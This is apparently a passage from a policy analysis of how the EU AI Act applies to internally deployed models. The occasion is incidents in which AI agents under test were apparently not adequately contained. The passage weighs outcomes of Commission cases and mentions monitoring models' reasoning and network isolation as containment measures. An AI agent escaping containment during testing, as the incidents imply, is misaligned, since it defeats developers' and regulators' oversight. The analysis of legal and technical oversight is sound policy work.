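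*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memo for the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, predates the incidents. It sets out four ways to read the Act as covering internal deployment, then tests them against the research exceptions. Recital 97 gives these readings some support, because after the passage on internal use it adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

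People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support, since it requires providers to assess risks that may come from a model's development. The chapter's first recital also refers to development before release. But the chapter is a voluntary way to comply with the Act and cannot extend the law to models that the Act excludes.

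The argument for an exemption is strongest for a model that a company built purely for research and never meant to release. It is weaker for a model that the company was testing shortly before launch, because providers must do much of their risk assessment before launch. In both cases, EU courts can decide the question by interpreting the law, without taking a view on how to contain an AI agent.

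### What the outcomes would show

| Possible outcome | Evidence about legal power | Evidence about technical authority |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission drops the cases because the tests were research | The Act has a large gap before release | None |
| It fines a company for incomplete or misleading answers | The AI Office can compel disclosure | None |
| A company improves containment after an investigation opens | The threat of penalties works | Slight, unless it accepts the office's reasons |
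| The Commission explains what adequate containment requires, and developers or regulators outside its reach adopt the explanation | Little | Strong |
| Independent experts reject the Commission's technical findings | It may still be able to impose a fine | Strong evidence against |

A large fine would probably attract the most attention, but it would be little evidence that the office had judged the technology correctly. A victory in court would not settle the matter either, because EU judges traditionally give the Commission some latitude on complex technical assessments, though they can review the size of a fine in full. If they upheld its decision, they might have found only that its reasoning was sound enough to be lawful.

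Dropping the cases would embarrass the EU, but it would not show that the chapter's methods were poor. The AI Office could still publish what it had learned about containing agents during tests. Developers might trust that advice more if it came without a penalty.

In an early commentary on the cases from outside Europe, Zhang advises Chinese developers to build compliance into training and testing now, because European and American regulators are moving in that direction. The recommended measures include monitoring models' written reasoning, isolating networks more strongly and reporting security incidents. Chinese companies that took this advice would be preparing for the law they expected, which would not show that they trusted the AI Office to know how best to contain a model.
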